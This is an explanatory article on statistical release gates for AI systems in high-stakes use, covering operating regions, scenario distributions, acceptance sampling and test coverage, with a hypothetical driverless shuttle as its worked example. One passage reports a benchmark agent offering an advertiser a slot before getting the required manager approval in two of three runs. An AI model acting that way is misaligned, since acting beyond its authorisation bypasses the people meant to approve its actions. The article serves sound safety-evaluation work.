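# Statistical release gates for AI systems in high-stakes use

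## What a statistical release gate is

A statistical release gate is a rule for deciding whether an AI system may enter service, and where. Before testing begins, an assessor (a regulator, a hospital, a city or the developer itself) states where the system would be used, how often each kind of situation arises there, what counts as a failure and how rare failures must be. Testers then sample situations at random in those proportions and run the system on them. The system may enter service only if the results show, at a stated confidence level, that it fails rarely enough, and only under the conditions the tests represented.

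The method is older than AI. During the Second World War, the US military had to judge batches of bullets. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship, but untested batches might have malfunctioned in battle, so inspectors tested a random sample and accepted or rejected the whole batch on the result. The purpose of such acceptance sampling is to decide whether a batch is acceptable, not to estimate its quality, according to *What is Acceptance Sampling?* in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's handbook. Software engineers later adapted the idea. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), written for suppliers of the European Space Agency, recommends random test cases that arise as often in testing as in actual use, as a basis for deciding whether software is ready for delivery.

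The EU AI Act and the main US risk framework both expect evidence of safety before deployment. Levy and Perl (2026) point out in *Bounding the Black Box* that neither gives a number for acceptable risk or a method for checking it. They propose that a public authority first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers, and that testers then sample from that range. Separating the two steps is useful in practice because how much risk to accept is a question of values, which testing can't answer.

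### The five parts of a gate

A hypothetical driverless shuttle carries passengers around a town. Dry days account for 60% of its trips, wet days for 15%, dry nights for 20% and wet nights for 5%. The town will accept at most one serious failure per 10,000 trips and wants 95% confidence that the shuttle meets this limit. Every figure about the shuttle is invented. The shuttle's release gate has five parts.

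1. The *operating region* is the set of conditions, tasks, users and permitted actions for which the town means to approve the shuttle: here, passenger trips on the town's streets, by day and night, in dry and wet weather.
2. The *scenario distribution* gives the probability of each scenario in real use. A scenario is one situation, described over time and specific enough to run as a test. For the shuttle, one trip is one scenario, and the four percentages are a first, coarse distribution.
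3. The *definition of failure* settles which outcomes count. A trip is a serious failure if the shuttle causes a collision that injures someone or could have.
4. The *pass mark* is the highest failure probability the gate accepts, together with the confidence required: one in 10,000, at 95%.
5. The *decision rule* turns results into a verdict. In its simplest form, which NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?* sets out, it consists of two numbers, the size of the sample and the most failures it may contain. For the shuttle, about 30,000 trips with no serious failure would do; the arithmetic belongs with the setting of the pass mark.

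People often run the operating region and the scenario distribution together. Engineers in driving and aviation speak of an operational design domain (ODD), the operating conditions a system is designed to function in. An ODD that lists wet nights leaves open how common they are. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, add the missing frequencies and so arrive at an exact quantity, the failure probability per scenario. This is the chance that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from the distribution. If the region divides into parts, with shares w₁, w₂ and so on, and the system fails in each part with probability θ₁, θ₂ and so on, the overall failure probability is

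θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ.

Suppose the shuttle's true failure rates, which nobody knows before testing, are these:

| Condition | Share of trips | Serious failures per 10,000 trips | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 60% | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Wet day | 15% | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Dry night | 20% | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Wet night | 5% | 8.0 | 0.40 |
| All trips | 100% | | 0.77 |

The mix of trips used to test a shuttle affects whether it seems safe enough to release. At 0.77 serious failures per 10,000 trips, the shuttle is good enough. Testers who gave each condition an equal number of trips would expect about 2.4 per 10,000 and think the same shuttle unacceptable, while testers who drove only on dry days would expect 0.2 and think it excellent.

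The definition of failure needs as much care, because someone has to apply it thousands of times. Zhao and colleagues let the assessor choose whether failure means a crash, a death, a near miss or a human taking over. Outside driving, the choice is harder. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions) a day's work among simulated colleagues, and listed what the agent must and must not do in each task. When five models graded runs without those written checks, four missed more than half of the failed runs. A gate with a vague definition of failure can admit a bad system because the grader overlooks its failures.

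### Why results count only as rates

In conventional software, a programmer can usually trace a failed test to a defect and remove it. A learned system's behaviour comes from a great many parameters that an algorithm has adjusted to fit examples, so when it labels a panda as a gibbon, there is no faulty line to correct. Wiesbrock (2026) concludes in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that a single misclassification cannot show such a system to be defective. Counterexamples probably always exist, and a user may be quite content with one error in 10,000 cases.

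Under a decision rule that allows the shuttle no failures in 30,000 trips, one serious failure ends the attempt. But this means only that the town still lacks the evidence it asked for, since a shuttle well inside the limit will sometimes fail during a long test. A different plan, fixed before the test, could have allowed one failure in about 47,000 trips and given the same confidence.

A single success is also not enough to clear a system for release. In one CoworkerBench task, the agent acts as a television programming director who needs the sales manager's agreement before offering an advertiser a new slot. In three runs of this task, the benchmark's best agent, Astra 6.2, waited for approval once and made the offer too early twice. Across the benchmark, it solved 84.0% of tasks at least once in three runs but only 50.0% in all three. The gap widens with more runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability*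 (2026) reports 20 trials on each of 507 business tasks, in which the model Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.89% of tasks and every time on 17.60%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that agents built on language models behave partly at random, so the same agent can pass and fail the same task under identical conditions. For these systems, chance affects both which scenario comes up and how the system handles it, so the failure probability per scenario has to average over both.

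### Independent draws and the meaning of confidence

Counting failures gives a sound basis for a verdict only if the draws are independent, meaning that the choice and outcome of one test don't affect the next. If each trip fails with the same probability θ, independently of the others, then a particular sequence of t trips with k failures has probability θᵏ(1 − θ)ᵗ⁻ᵏ, and the rest of the statistics follows from that expression. Real testing easily breaks these assumptions. Three hundred wet-night trips on one stormy evening, past the same roadworks, give far less information than 300 independent draws. A software update halfway through changes θ. The 10,140 runs in *One Success Isn't Reliability* are 20 trials on each of 507 tasks, not 10,140 separate scenarios, so its uncertainty estimates come from resampling whole tasks, with all 20 outcomes of each task kept together.

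Given independent draws, the chance that the shuttle completes 30,000 trips without a serious failure depends on its true failure rate:

| True serious failures per 10,000 trips | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 22% |
| 0.77 | 10% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.2% |

In this table, a shuttle exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time and any worse shuttle passes less often. The procedure therefore rejects unacceptable shuttles at least 95% of the time, so its confidence level is 95%. The standards body ASTM likewise describes confidence as a property of the method over many repetitions.

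A shuttle that has passed may still be much less than 95% likely to be acceptable. If a manufacturer's shuttles are all slightly worse than the limit, nearly one in twenty will pass, and every one that passes will be unacceptable. To estimate the probability that a particular shuttle is acceptable, the town needs to combine the test results with prior knowledge about the shuttle, which Bayesian methods can do. Allowing repeated attempts also raises a shuttle's chance of passing. A shuttle exactly at the limit that takes the whole test 20 times, with fresh trips each time, has a 64% chance of passing at least once. The town therefore has to fix both the number of attempts and the pass mark in advance. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) likewise calls for setting minimum acceptable results before the runs begin.

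SEBoK's *Acceptance Sampling (glossary)*, an entry in a systems engineering reference, distinguishes consumer risk, the risk of accepting something bad, from producer risk, the risk of rejecting something good. The 95% confidence level limits only consumer risk, as the table shows. Our shuttle at 0.77 meets the town's requirement but would still fail this gate nine times in ten. To pass reliably, its developer needs a much better shuttle or a longer test that allows a few failures.

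Some gates in use for AI don't account for statistical confidence. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes one that approves an agent if its pass rate in simulation is at least 95%, sends it to a human reviewer if the rate is between 80% and 95%, and blocks it otherwise. An agent is approved whether it passes 19 of 20 tests or 1,900 of 2,000. But at 95% confidence, the smaller test rules out only failure rates above about 22%, while the larger one rules out rates above about 6%.

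### Testing to accept and testing to find faults

Most testing looks for faults so that developers can remove them. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, call this debug testing and distinguish it from operational testing, which runs the software on the inputs expected in use and waits for failures to appear. A release gate needs operational testing. Debug testers choose inputs they expect to cause failures, so the number of failures they find is a poor guide to how often users will meet one. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation, so a team could remove many of them and leave the software hardly any safer.

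Whether debug testing is the better way to find faults depends on where the fault lies. A shuttle might have a single fault that causes five serious failures per 10,000 trips, all on wet nights. A thousand trips drawn from the scenario distribution would include about 50 wet nights and expose the fault 39% of the time. A thousand trips split equally among the four conditions would include 250 wet nights and expose it 92% of the time. If the same number of failures all occurred on dry days instead, the equal split would expose the fault 19% of the time, compared with 39% for trips drawn from the scenario distribution. Zhao and colleagues use a model of this kind, taken from Frankl and colleagues, to show that neither approach always produces the safer vehicle. The model assumes that a repair removes the fault and adds no new one, which is hard to accept for a neural network whose developers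 must retrain it.

Published benchmarks for AI agents are often closer to searches for faults than their percentages suggest. Barres and colleagues generated 3,354 tasks and kept 100, each of which at least one of four models had failed at least once. Choosing tasks this way exposes weaknesses well, but it means that the best agent's 50.0% does not estimate how many ordinary workdays would go wrong. A 2026 NIST publication makes a related distinction, according to ExecutiveGov, between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy across the broader population of similar questions. A gate concerns the broader population, with each kind of case counted in proportion to how often it occurs.

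### The verified region

A system that passes its gate has a verified region, the part of the operating region for which the evidence supports approval. The verified region can be smaller than the operating region. For example, the town might begin with a gate only for dry days and draw every test from dry-day trips. At 0.2 serious failures per 10,000 trips, the shuttle has a 55% chance of completing 30,000 trips without a serious failure. If it does, it can carry passengers on dry days, which make up 60% of the intended service, while testing continues for the other conditions. Each later gate it passes, such as one for dry nights or wet days, adds those conditions to the verified region.

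This shuttle could, with luck, pass a single gate for the whole region on its average failure rate, even though it has eight serious failures per 10,000 trips on wet nights. Releasing it in stages, with a separate gate for wet nights, would almost certainly keep it off the road in those conditions.

Developers of driverless cars already expand in roughly this way. In Stanford's *Advancing responsible AI in high-stakes environments*, Mykel Kochenderfer, who works on validating safety-critical systems, recommends first simulating scenarios distributed as they are in the real world, then deploying on a limited scale, then expanding gradually, citing Waymo's start in places such as San Francisco. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) similarly advises releasing AI agents only within validated limits. Gradual expansion becomes a gate only when the developer has decided beforehand what evidence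 is required to expand to the next area.

### Other grounds for release

Assessors approved dangerous machinery long before statistical tests of this kind existed, and they can still base a release decision on other grounds, such as a formal proof that a system has some property for every input in a defined range. Researchers have produced such proofs for a small neural network that helps aircraft avoid collisions, but Levy and Perl report that computing them becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons.

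Evidence about the development process supports a more indirect inference, that careful and traceable work leaves few faults. The aviation software standard DO-178 relies on this inference. Expert judgement is used wherever knowledge is incomplete. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expect it to remain necessary for that reason.

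A safety case combines all of these in a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a given use. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how evidence in such an argument supports smaller claims, which in turn support one overall claim. A statistical gate's result can be one piece of that evidence, or the argument can depend on it almost entirely.

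How far a release decision can rely on such a test depends on the system. Thirty thousand shuttle trips are a feasible test, but nobody can run an airliner's controls for the billion hours that its safety target would require. A town also knows fairly well how many of its nights are wet, but the developer of a general-purpose model may know much less about how it will be used, because people can give it tasks nobody specified. When is such a test enough to justify a release decision, and when does the decision need other support as well?

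## Defining the operating region

A gate's verdict covers only the operating region that the assessor wrote down before testing, so a vague region leaves it unclear what has been approved. If the town approves its shuttle for wet weather, the testers and the operator could disagree in good faith about whether it may drive through a flooded underpass. The town therefore has to define the region, including conditions other than weather, before anyone draws a test from it.

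| What to settle | The town's first draft |
|---|---|
| Environment | The town's streets, day and night, in dry and wet weather, without snow or ice |
| Task | Carrying passengers between marked stops |
| Users | Seated passengers; children only with an adult |
| System version | One software release on one vehicle model with a fixed set of sensors |
| Permitted actions | Driving, overtaking parked vehicles, pulling over, calling a remote operator |
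| Scale of use | 200 trips a day |
| Boundary | The shuttle or its remote operator notices that conditions have left the region, and the shuttle stops somewhere safe |

A hospital would fill in the same rows with scanners and patient groups, and a language model developer would use tasks and kinds of request. The row for scale is easy to forget. The town's limit is a rate, so the harm it permits grows with the number of trips. At 200 trips a day, a service exactly at the limit has about seven serious failures a year. At 2,000 trips a day, it has 73 under the same approval.

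### The operational design domain

The ODD is the environmental part of this description. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid quote its formal definition from SAE International's J3016 standard. Under that definition, an ODD can apply to a whole driving automation system or to one feature of it. Its conditions include limits on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features.

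The definition does not specify which conditions to list. In *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, Khastgir (2020) supplied a checklist, known as PAS 1883, for the British standards body BSI. It has three main headings: scenery (fixed features such as roads, junctions and signs), environmental conditions (weather, airborne particles, light and radio connections) and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle's own speed). ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), usually called ISO 34503, made these headings part of an international standard, and BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is now a guide to applying that standard.

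Each heading divides into narrower ones. Under road surface, for example, Khastgir lists ice, flooding, mirage, snow, standing water, wet road and contamination such as leaves or oil. Some entries have suggested measurements, such as 7.6 to 50 millimetres an hour for heavy rain and less than 1 lux of light for night. Choosing a general heading includes everything beneath it, so a town that allows rain without further limits also allows cloudbursts.

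The 2020 document includes an ODD from a trial of automated vehicles in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, and it shows how easily a limit can be left out. The checklist version allows snow and standing water in "small depths only", but the version written in sentences allows both without the depth limit. Even the checklist doesn't tell an operator how deep is too deep, which is why ISO calls for objective boundaries.

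An ODD is also specific to a particular part of a system. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes how aviation engineers divide the conditions for a whole product among its functions, subsystems and components, so that each layer has its own ODD. The shuttle's ODD includes rain, so the ODD for its camera network would also have to include drops on the lens.

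### A region filed with a regulator

A working ODD can be much shorter than the standards suggest. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission contains the ODD that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved on 21 November 2025. Two maps mark the permitted areas of northern and southern California, which now include San Diego and Sacramento. The accompanying statement allows driverless operation on freeways, city streets, rural roads, car parks and driveways, at every speed limit and every hour. It also allows driverless operation in all rain and fog, but not when snow or ice has built up widely on the road.

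Apart from the maps, the statement had not changed since an approval in March 2025. It applies to both Waymo's Jaguar cars and the newer Ojai vehicle. Waymo may narrow the conditions for some or all of its cars at any time, for example around certain road features or in certain weather. Waymo has designed its cars to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", normally a stable stop, if they encounter conditions outside the limits in force at the time.

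This wording may be enough for a regulator deciding where cars may go, but a statistical gate would need more precise terms. "Widespread" snow has no numerical threshold, so two testers could disagree about whether a given morning counts. "All rain" groups drizzle with cloudbursts, although they may differ greatly in danger and frequency.

### Lists, ontologies and recorded data

Experts have traditionally written ODDs as lists, early in development. A list is easy to read and check, but a simple list of permitted values can't show that one condition depends on another. Khastgir gives the example of a vehicle that may use motorways only when it isn't raining. A list that permits both motorways and rain would wrongly allow the vehicle to use motorways in the rain.

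An ontology can express such dependencies because it is a structured list of the entities in a domain, their properties and the relations between them. For the shuttle, the entities include roads and vehicles, the properties include water depth and speed, and one relation might lower the permitted speed as the water gets deeper. The operating region is then every combination of values that satisfies all these rules. SAE's *Ontology and Lexicon for Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicle Behaviors and Maneuvers* (2023) relates driving manoeuvres to ODD elements and to the events a vehicle must detect. But someone has to know the rules to write them down, and in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) consider some of them almost impossible to define beforehand, particularly those that depend on complex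 processes like weather.

Their alternative is to derive the region from records of past operation. Each recorded condition becomes a point, with one coordinate per parameter, and the method places a smooth bump of height 1 over it. A new condition x scores

αᵢ(x) = exp(−dᵢ²/2)

against recorded point i, where dᵢ is the distance between them in units of the bump's width. The method sets the widths from the spacing of neighbouring points, so that bumps in well-recorded areas join up and isolated points have little reach. It then combines the scores:

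α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − αₙ(x)).

Two neighbours that each give a score of 0.6 combine to give 0.84. If engineers supply examples that lie outside the region, the method shrinks nearby bumps until those examples score low enough. Finally, it uses recorded conditions held back from the construction to choose a threshold, and anything scoring above that threshold is inside the region. The engineers might accept a 10% chance of wrongly excluding another condition of the recorded kind.

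Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two aircraft collision-avoidance systems whose operating regions they already knew. They used 622,110 recorded points for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one, then classified a million new points for each. More than 99% of the points that the method placed inside the region were actually inside. Labelling every point "inside" would have been right 79% of the time for the vertical system and 74% for the horizontal one. But at the 10% threshold, the method covered only 59% of the vertical system's true region and 46% of the horizontal system's, because the recorded flights never entered large parts of either.

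The researchers also compared the bump method with a simpler one, the convex hull, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the data. Suppose the shuttle's records include fast trips on dry roads and slow trips through deep water. A convex hull would also include moderately fast trips through moderately deep water, which nobody has tried. In a test on a deliberately excluded part of the vertical system's region, the convex hull wrongly admitted 54.7% of the points, compared with 4.2% for the bump method. After the researchers supplied outside examples from that part, the bump method's rate fell to 0.55%.

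These are good results for reconstructing a boundary, but the boundary encloses the conditions people recorded, some of which may be dangerous. If a shuttle had often driven through floods, its derived region would include floods. Christensen and colleagues therefore present the method as a support for expert judgement. For the town, it would be sensible for experts to write the exclusions and rules, and to use recorded trips to find where the written region differs from conditions on the streets. For example, a draft that doesn't mention fog is incomplete if the records contain many trips in fog.

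### Measuring coverage

Once the operating region is defined, testers can measure how much of it they have tested. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects developers to show that their test data cover the whole operational design domain (ODD). Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) express this coverage as a count in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. Their example is VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots on climbing and descending. Its ODD has five parameters: the height difference between two aircraft, the climb rate of each, the time until they are closest and the system's previous advice.

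1. Merge parameters that describe nearly the same thing, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. VerticalCAS has so few parameters that the researchers skipped this step.
2. Find out which parameters depend on each other. Here, the height differences that matter depend on the time left.
3. Remove combinations that can't occur or can't matter. An aircraft limited to 3,200 feet a minute can close about 53 feet a second, and a near-collision means coming within 100 feet. With ten seconds left, a height difference of more than about 633 feet is therefore safe. The researchers also removed cases in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically.
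4. Cut each remaining parameter into bins, with finer bins where small differences matter more for safety. A cell is one combination of bins.
5. Count the cells that contain at least one test, and list the empty ones as scenarios to run next.

A full grid for VerticalCAS has 55,296,000 cells. Giving the other aircraft's climb rate and the previous advice one bin each reduces this to 192,000, and the removals in step 3 reduce it to 76,416. Existing simulations had produced 1.97 million rows of data but reached only 2,001 of those 76,416 cells, or 2.62%. Nobody had designed the simulations for coverage, and the result shows how repetitive a large dataset can be.

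Most of the reduction came from the two single bins, but using them leaves gaps in testing that the score doesn't show. In the simulations the other aircraft always flew level, so even a perfect score would leave encounters with a climbing aircraft untested. The previous advice helps determine the next advice, but a cell counts as covered whichever of the nine possible values of the previous advice the test used.

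Even full coverage would not establish the system's failure rate. A cell counts as covered once a single scenario falls inside it, whether or not the system behaved correctly, and Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. If the system passed its only test in every cell, each pass would rule out only failure rates above 95% in that cell, at 95% confidence. Suppose one cell made up 1% of real use and the system failed in it half the time. The system would have a 50% chance of passing the cell's single test, but failures in that cell alone would number 50 per 10,000 uses.

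The count also gives every cell equal weight, whereas the overall failure probability weights each cell by how often it occurs. A follow-up paper from the same group, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), distinguishes completeness (tests reach every relevant combination) from representativeness (tests follow the intended frequencies). A gate needs the frequencies, which come from the scenario distribution.

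### One wet cell or three

The town's draft puts all wet weather together, whereas PAS 1883 separates wet roads, standing water and flooding. Whether the town should follow it depends on what the split would reveal and how many tests it would take. Counting day and night together, a fifth of the shuttle's trips are wet, with 2.75 serious failures per 10,000. Suppose that average breaks down like this:

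| Road surface | Share of all trips | Serious failures per 10,000 trips | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet road | 18% | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Standing water | 1.8% | 10 | 0.18 |
| Flooded road | 0.2% | 140 | 0.28 |
| All wet trips | 20% | 2.75 | 0.55 |

Floods affect one in 500 of the shuttle's trips and cause over a third of its serious failures. A single gate for the whole region could easily miss this, because the overall rate of serious failures, 0.77 per 10,000 trips, is within the town's limit. The gate's 30,000 trips would include about 60 on flooded roads, and there is a 43% chance that none of those 60 would end in a serious failure.

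A separate gate for all wet weather would be too restrictive. At a wet-weather rate of 2.75 per 10,000, the shuttle would have less than a 0.1% chance of passing, so the town would keep it off ordinary wet roads, where it is well within the limit. The town would lose 18% of its service because of conditions that affect 2% of it.

Splitting the operating region into cells requires more testing, since each cell that must meet the limit separately needs about 30,000 failure-free trips. Collecting 30,000 flooded trips at their natural frequency would take 15 million trips, or about 205 years at 200 a day. The number of cells multiplies as the town adds attributes. Three surfaces, five bands of rain, three levels of light and five densities of traffic make 225 cells. Thirty thousand trips spread evenly over them give 133 per cell, and 133 trips without a failure rule out only failure rates above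 about 2.2%, which is 220 times the limit.

The town doesn't know the true failure rates when it decides how to divide the operating region, so it has to split where engineers have a reason to expect the shuttle to behave differently. They have one for deep water, which can hide lane markings and potholes, reflect lights and reduce grip. It makes sense to use three cells here. The town includes wet roads in the first gate, bans flooded ones and leaves standing water for separate tests later. The remaining region still contains 98% of trips and has a failure rate of 0.32 per 10,000. The shuttle's chance of completing 30,000 trips without a serious failure rises from 10% to 39%.

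The term "wet road" needs a measurable limit, such as no water deeper than two centimetres anywhere on the route. Standing water tends to collect in dips, so the operator could map the dips and close those streets after heavy rain. Rainfall is a less reliable limit because, as Khastgir warns, an average from a rain gauge or radar may be far below what is falling on the vehicle at that moment.

### Crossing the boundary

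Excluding floods from a system's operating region doesn't prevent the system from encountering them. ISO distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD), which describes the system, from the target operational domain, which describes the real conditions of its intended use. ISO expects those to include conditions that no one anticipated when writing the ODD. A trip can also start inside the operating region and leave it ten minutes later, when a blocked drain floods the road.

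The shuttle therefore has to handle the boundary of its operating region, and the town should test that ability like any other. Under PAS 1883, the automated system must monitor both itself and the conditions of its ODD while driving. During a trial, a safety operator or dispatcher may watch the conditions instead. When conditions are about to leave the region, the system can continue in a restricted mode, ask a person to take over, or carry out a manoeuvre that ends in a stable stop. Asking a person to take over works only if somebody is ready to respond, so a shuttle with nobody at the controls can't use that option.

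The shuttle's failure rate depends on how well it detects floods. If it recognised every flood in time, floods would add nothing. If it recognised nine in ten, they would add 0.028 serious failures per 10,000 trips. If it recognised only half, they would add 0.14, which is more than all its dry-day driving adds, although floods affect one trip in 500. These figures assume that every stop is safe, but stopping on a level crossing is dangerous. The town should include trips that cross the boundary in its tests and follow each one until the shuttle has stopped. ISO also recommends testing outside the ODD, to make sure nobody can use the system in situations it wasn't built for.

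The combined score that Christensen and colleagues use to draw a region can also serve as a monitor. It falls gradually as conditions move away from the recorded ones, so an operator could set one level for a warning and a lower one for a stop. But it responds only to parameters that someone chose to measure. If water depth isn't among them, the score can stay high while the shuttle drives into a flood.

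### When the model's competence doesn't match the written region

People describe operating regions in familiar terms such as rain, darkness and junctions. A neural network receives arrays of numbers, and the situations it handles badly may not correspond to any of those terms. Ryan and McDermid show a picture of street art on a building that an image-recognition model labelled as a bus. They also cite the 2018 death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The automated driving system kept changing its classification of the woman, who was pushing a bicycle, and lost track of her path each time. A list of weather and road types would not have identified either scene as difficult. Conversely, a particular model may easily handle fog, which people find difficult.

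Ryan and McDermid conclude that testing built around a human description of the operating region can create false confidence. They would start from the written region, probe the trained model to find where it actually works, and use the differences to design monitors and other protections. They say they don't yet know how feasible this is. Paardekooper and Borth (2024), in *Toward a Methodology for the Verification and Validation of AI-Based Systems*, describe the same gap between the words of an ODD and the statistics inside a model. They outline a way to connect the two, using a probabilistic model of the ODD, an analysis of how the AI can fail, and a model of how the whole system behaves in its surroundings, but they don't include a worked demonstration.

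For a statistical gate, this mismatch harms the boundary more than the measured overall failure rate. If the shuttle is bad at recognising people who push bicycles, trips drawn at random from real service will include such people about as often as passengers' trips will, so the measured rate will reflect the weakness even if nobody thought to list it. But the town can't exclude a weakness it hasn't identified, and the shuttle can't stop at a boundary that nobody has defined. Retraining can also change the shuttle's weak spots without changing the written region, so a new software version needs new evidence even if it will drive the same streets in the same weather.

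## Building the scenario distribution

An operating region lists the conditions a system may meet but not how often it meets them, and nobody can calculate an overall failure rate without those frequencies. Suppose a manufacturer offers the town a second shuttle model, which has 0.4 serious failures per 10,000 trips on dry days, 2 on wet days, 0.8 on dry nights and 4 on wet nights. Its overall rate could be anything from 0.4 to 4, depending on how often each condition occurs, so these four rates alone don't show whether it meets the town's limit of 1. In the town, the four conditions make up 60%, 15%, 20% and 5% of trips, which gives an overall rate of 0.90, within the limit.

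In an example from Wiesbrock, a developer promises a German customer that a classifier will label 90% of cat and dog pictures correctly. The classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Two experienced testers each choose 1,000 pictures. One takes 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%, while the other takes 900 dogs and 100 cats and measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, and on that mix the classifier is right 90.7% of the time. Published accuracy figures depend on the test mix in the same way. According to *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021), ordinary accuracy testing assumes that the test set represents actual use.

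Either tester could have reached 90.7% by weighting the results for cats and dogs by their real shares. The corrected figure would be less precise, though. The first tester has only 100 pictures of dogs, so the standard error would be about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 pictures in the real proportions.

*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) measures what volume of the space of possible scenarios is dangerous for a vehicle, rather than how often those scenarios occur, which avoids collecting large amounts of driving data. It offers a proof that this gives approximately the same results as using probabilities when comparing highly automated vehicles. That could help a buyer rank two shuttles, but the town can't compare a volume with a limit of one failure in 10,000 trips. The volume also depends on how testers describe the scenarios. If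 they use speeds from 0 to 50 km/h, half the volume lies above 25 km/h, but if they use braking distance, which grows with the square of speed, three-quarters of it does. Giving every scenario equal weight is therefore also a choice of distribution, and usually an unrealistic one.

### The operational profile

Software engineers worked on this problem long before driverless vehicles. In a 1987 book, John Musa and two co-authors introduced the operational profile, a complete list of the operations a system performs, with the probability of each. Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*, explains that its original purpose was to make testing as realistic as possible, so that reliability measurements would reflect real use.

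Musa's article for StickyMinds, *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, applies the profile to an AT&T service that forwarded telephone calls. The testers assigned 17% of their 500 test cases, or 85, to handling fax calls, in line with the profile. Within each operation, they chose among the kinds of input with equal probability.

Driving has no short list of operations like this, so engineers first need a way to describe situations at different levels of detail. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer's *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) proposed functional, logical and concrete levels. According to *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023), Neurohr and colleagues added an abstract level between functional and logical. The figures in this crossing-bicycle example come from *SceML* (2021), which presents a tool for modelling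 scenarios.

| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in ordinary language | The vehicle turns right at a junction while a bicycle crosses the street |
| Abstract | The same objects, relations and order of events in a formal language | A machine-readable statement that the bicycle is crossing during the turn |
| Logical | Parameters with ranges | Lane 2.5–3.5 m wide; vehicle at 1.0–2.0 m/s; bicycle at 0.8–1.2 m/s |
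| Concrete | One value for each parameter | Lane 3.0 m wide; vehicle at 1.3 m/s; bicycle at 1.0 m/s |

A computer can run only the concrete scenario as a test. The probabilities belong at the logical level. According to *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026), engineers can attach a distribution to each range at that level. Leaving the probabilities out can greatly change the estimated failure rate. Suppose a shuttle hits any bicycle going faster than 1.15 m/s. It fails in 12.5% of these scenarios if testers choose speeds evenly across the range, but in 1% if only one cyclist in a hundred rides that fast.

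### The failure probability as a weighted average

With a probability for every concrete scenario, the failure probability per scenario has an exact definition:

θ = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx.

Here x is a concrete scenario, p(x) is its probability density in real use, and the integral runs over the whole operating region. Zhao and colleagues set f(x) to 1 if the system fails in scenario x and to 0 if it doesn't. For a system that behaves partly at random, f(x) can instead be its probability of failing in x.

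Nobody can evaluate f for every scenario, so testers divide the region into cells. The share of cell i, wᵢ, is the integral of p(x) over that cell. Its failure rate, θᵢ, is the integral of f(x)p(x) over the cell, divided by wᵢ. Summing wᵢθᵢ over all the cells gives θ, the same calculation used for the first shuttle.

The cell's failure rate also depends on p(x), so the tests inside a cell need the right mix even when the cells' shares are correct. Suppose four-fifths of the town's wet days bring light rain and the rest bring heavy rain, and the second shuttle has one serious failure per 10,000 trips in light rain and six in heavy rain. Its rate for wet days is then 2 per 10,000. If testers used Musa's shortcut and chose light and heavy rain equally often, they would estimate 3.5. That error alone would raise the overall estimate from 0.90 to about 1.13 and make an acceptable shuttle appear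 unacceptable.

Wiesbrock's remedy is to keep dividing cells until the system is equally likely to fail anywhere within a given cell, so that the mix inside it would no longer matter. But Wiesbrock concedes that engineers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources, and recommends making the cells as fine as they can manage.

### Where the probabilities come from

**Usage logs.** If a service already exists, its logs are the most direct source. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, turn a log into a range for each cell's share. If m of M logged uses fall in a cell, they put its expected share between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is the weight given to beliefs held before seeing the log. With s = 2, 2 wet-night trips out of 40 logged bus trips give a range of 4.8% to 9.5%, and 20 out of 400 give 5.0% to 5.5%. The range covers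 only the influence of prior beliefs, not sampling error.

A log covers only the people who used the earlier service. The town's bus log leaves out anyone who drove because no bus ran at night, and any trip the operator cancelled in a storm, so it probably understates how common the hardest conditions are. The log must also record the features that define the cells. Tunctürk and colleagues tested language models that read chemical safety information, and grouped the chemicals by their number of hazard statements. That number is part of the answer the models are supposed to find, so sorting a real log would require a substitute, such as the size of the molecule.

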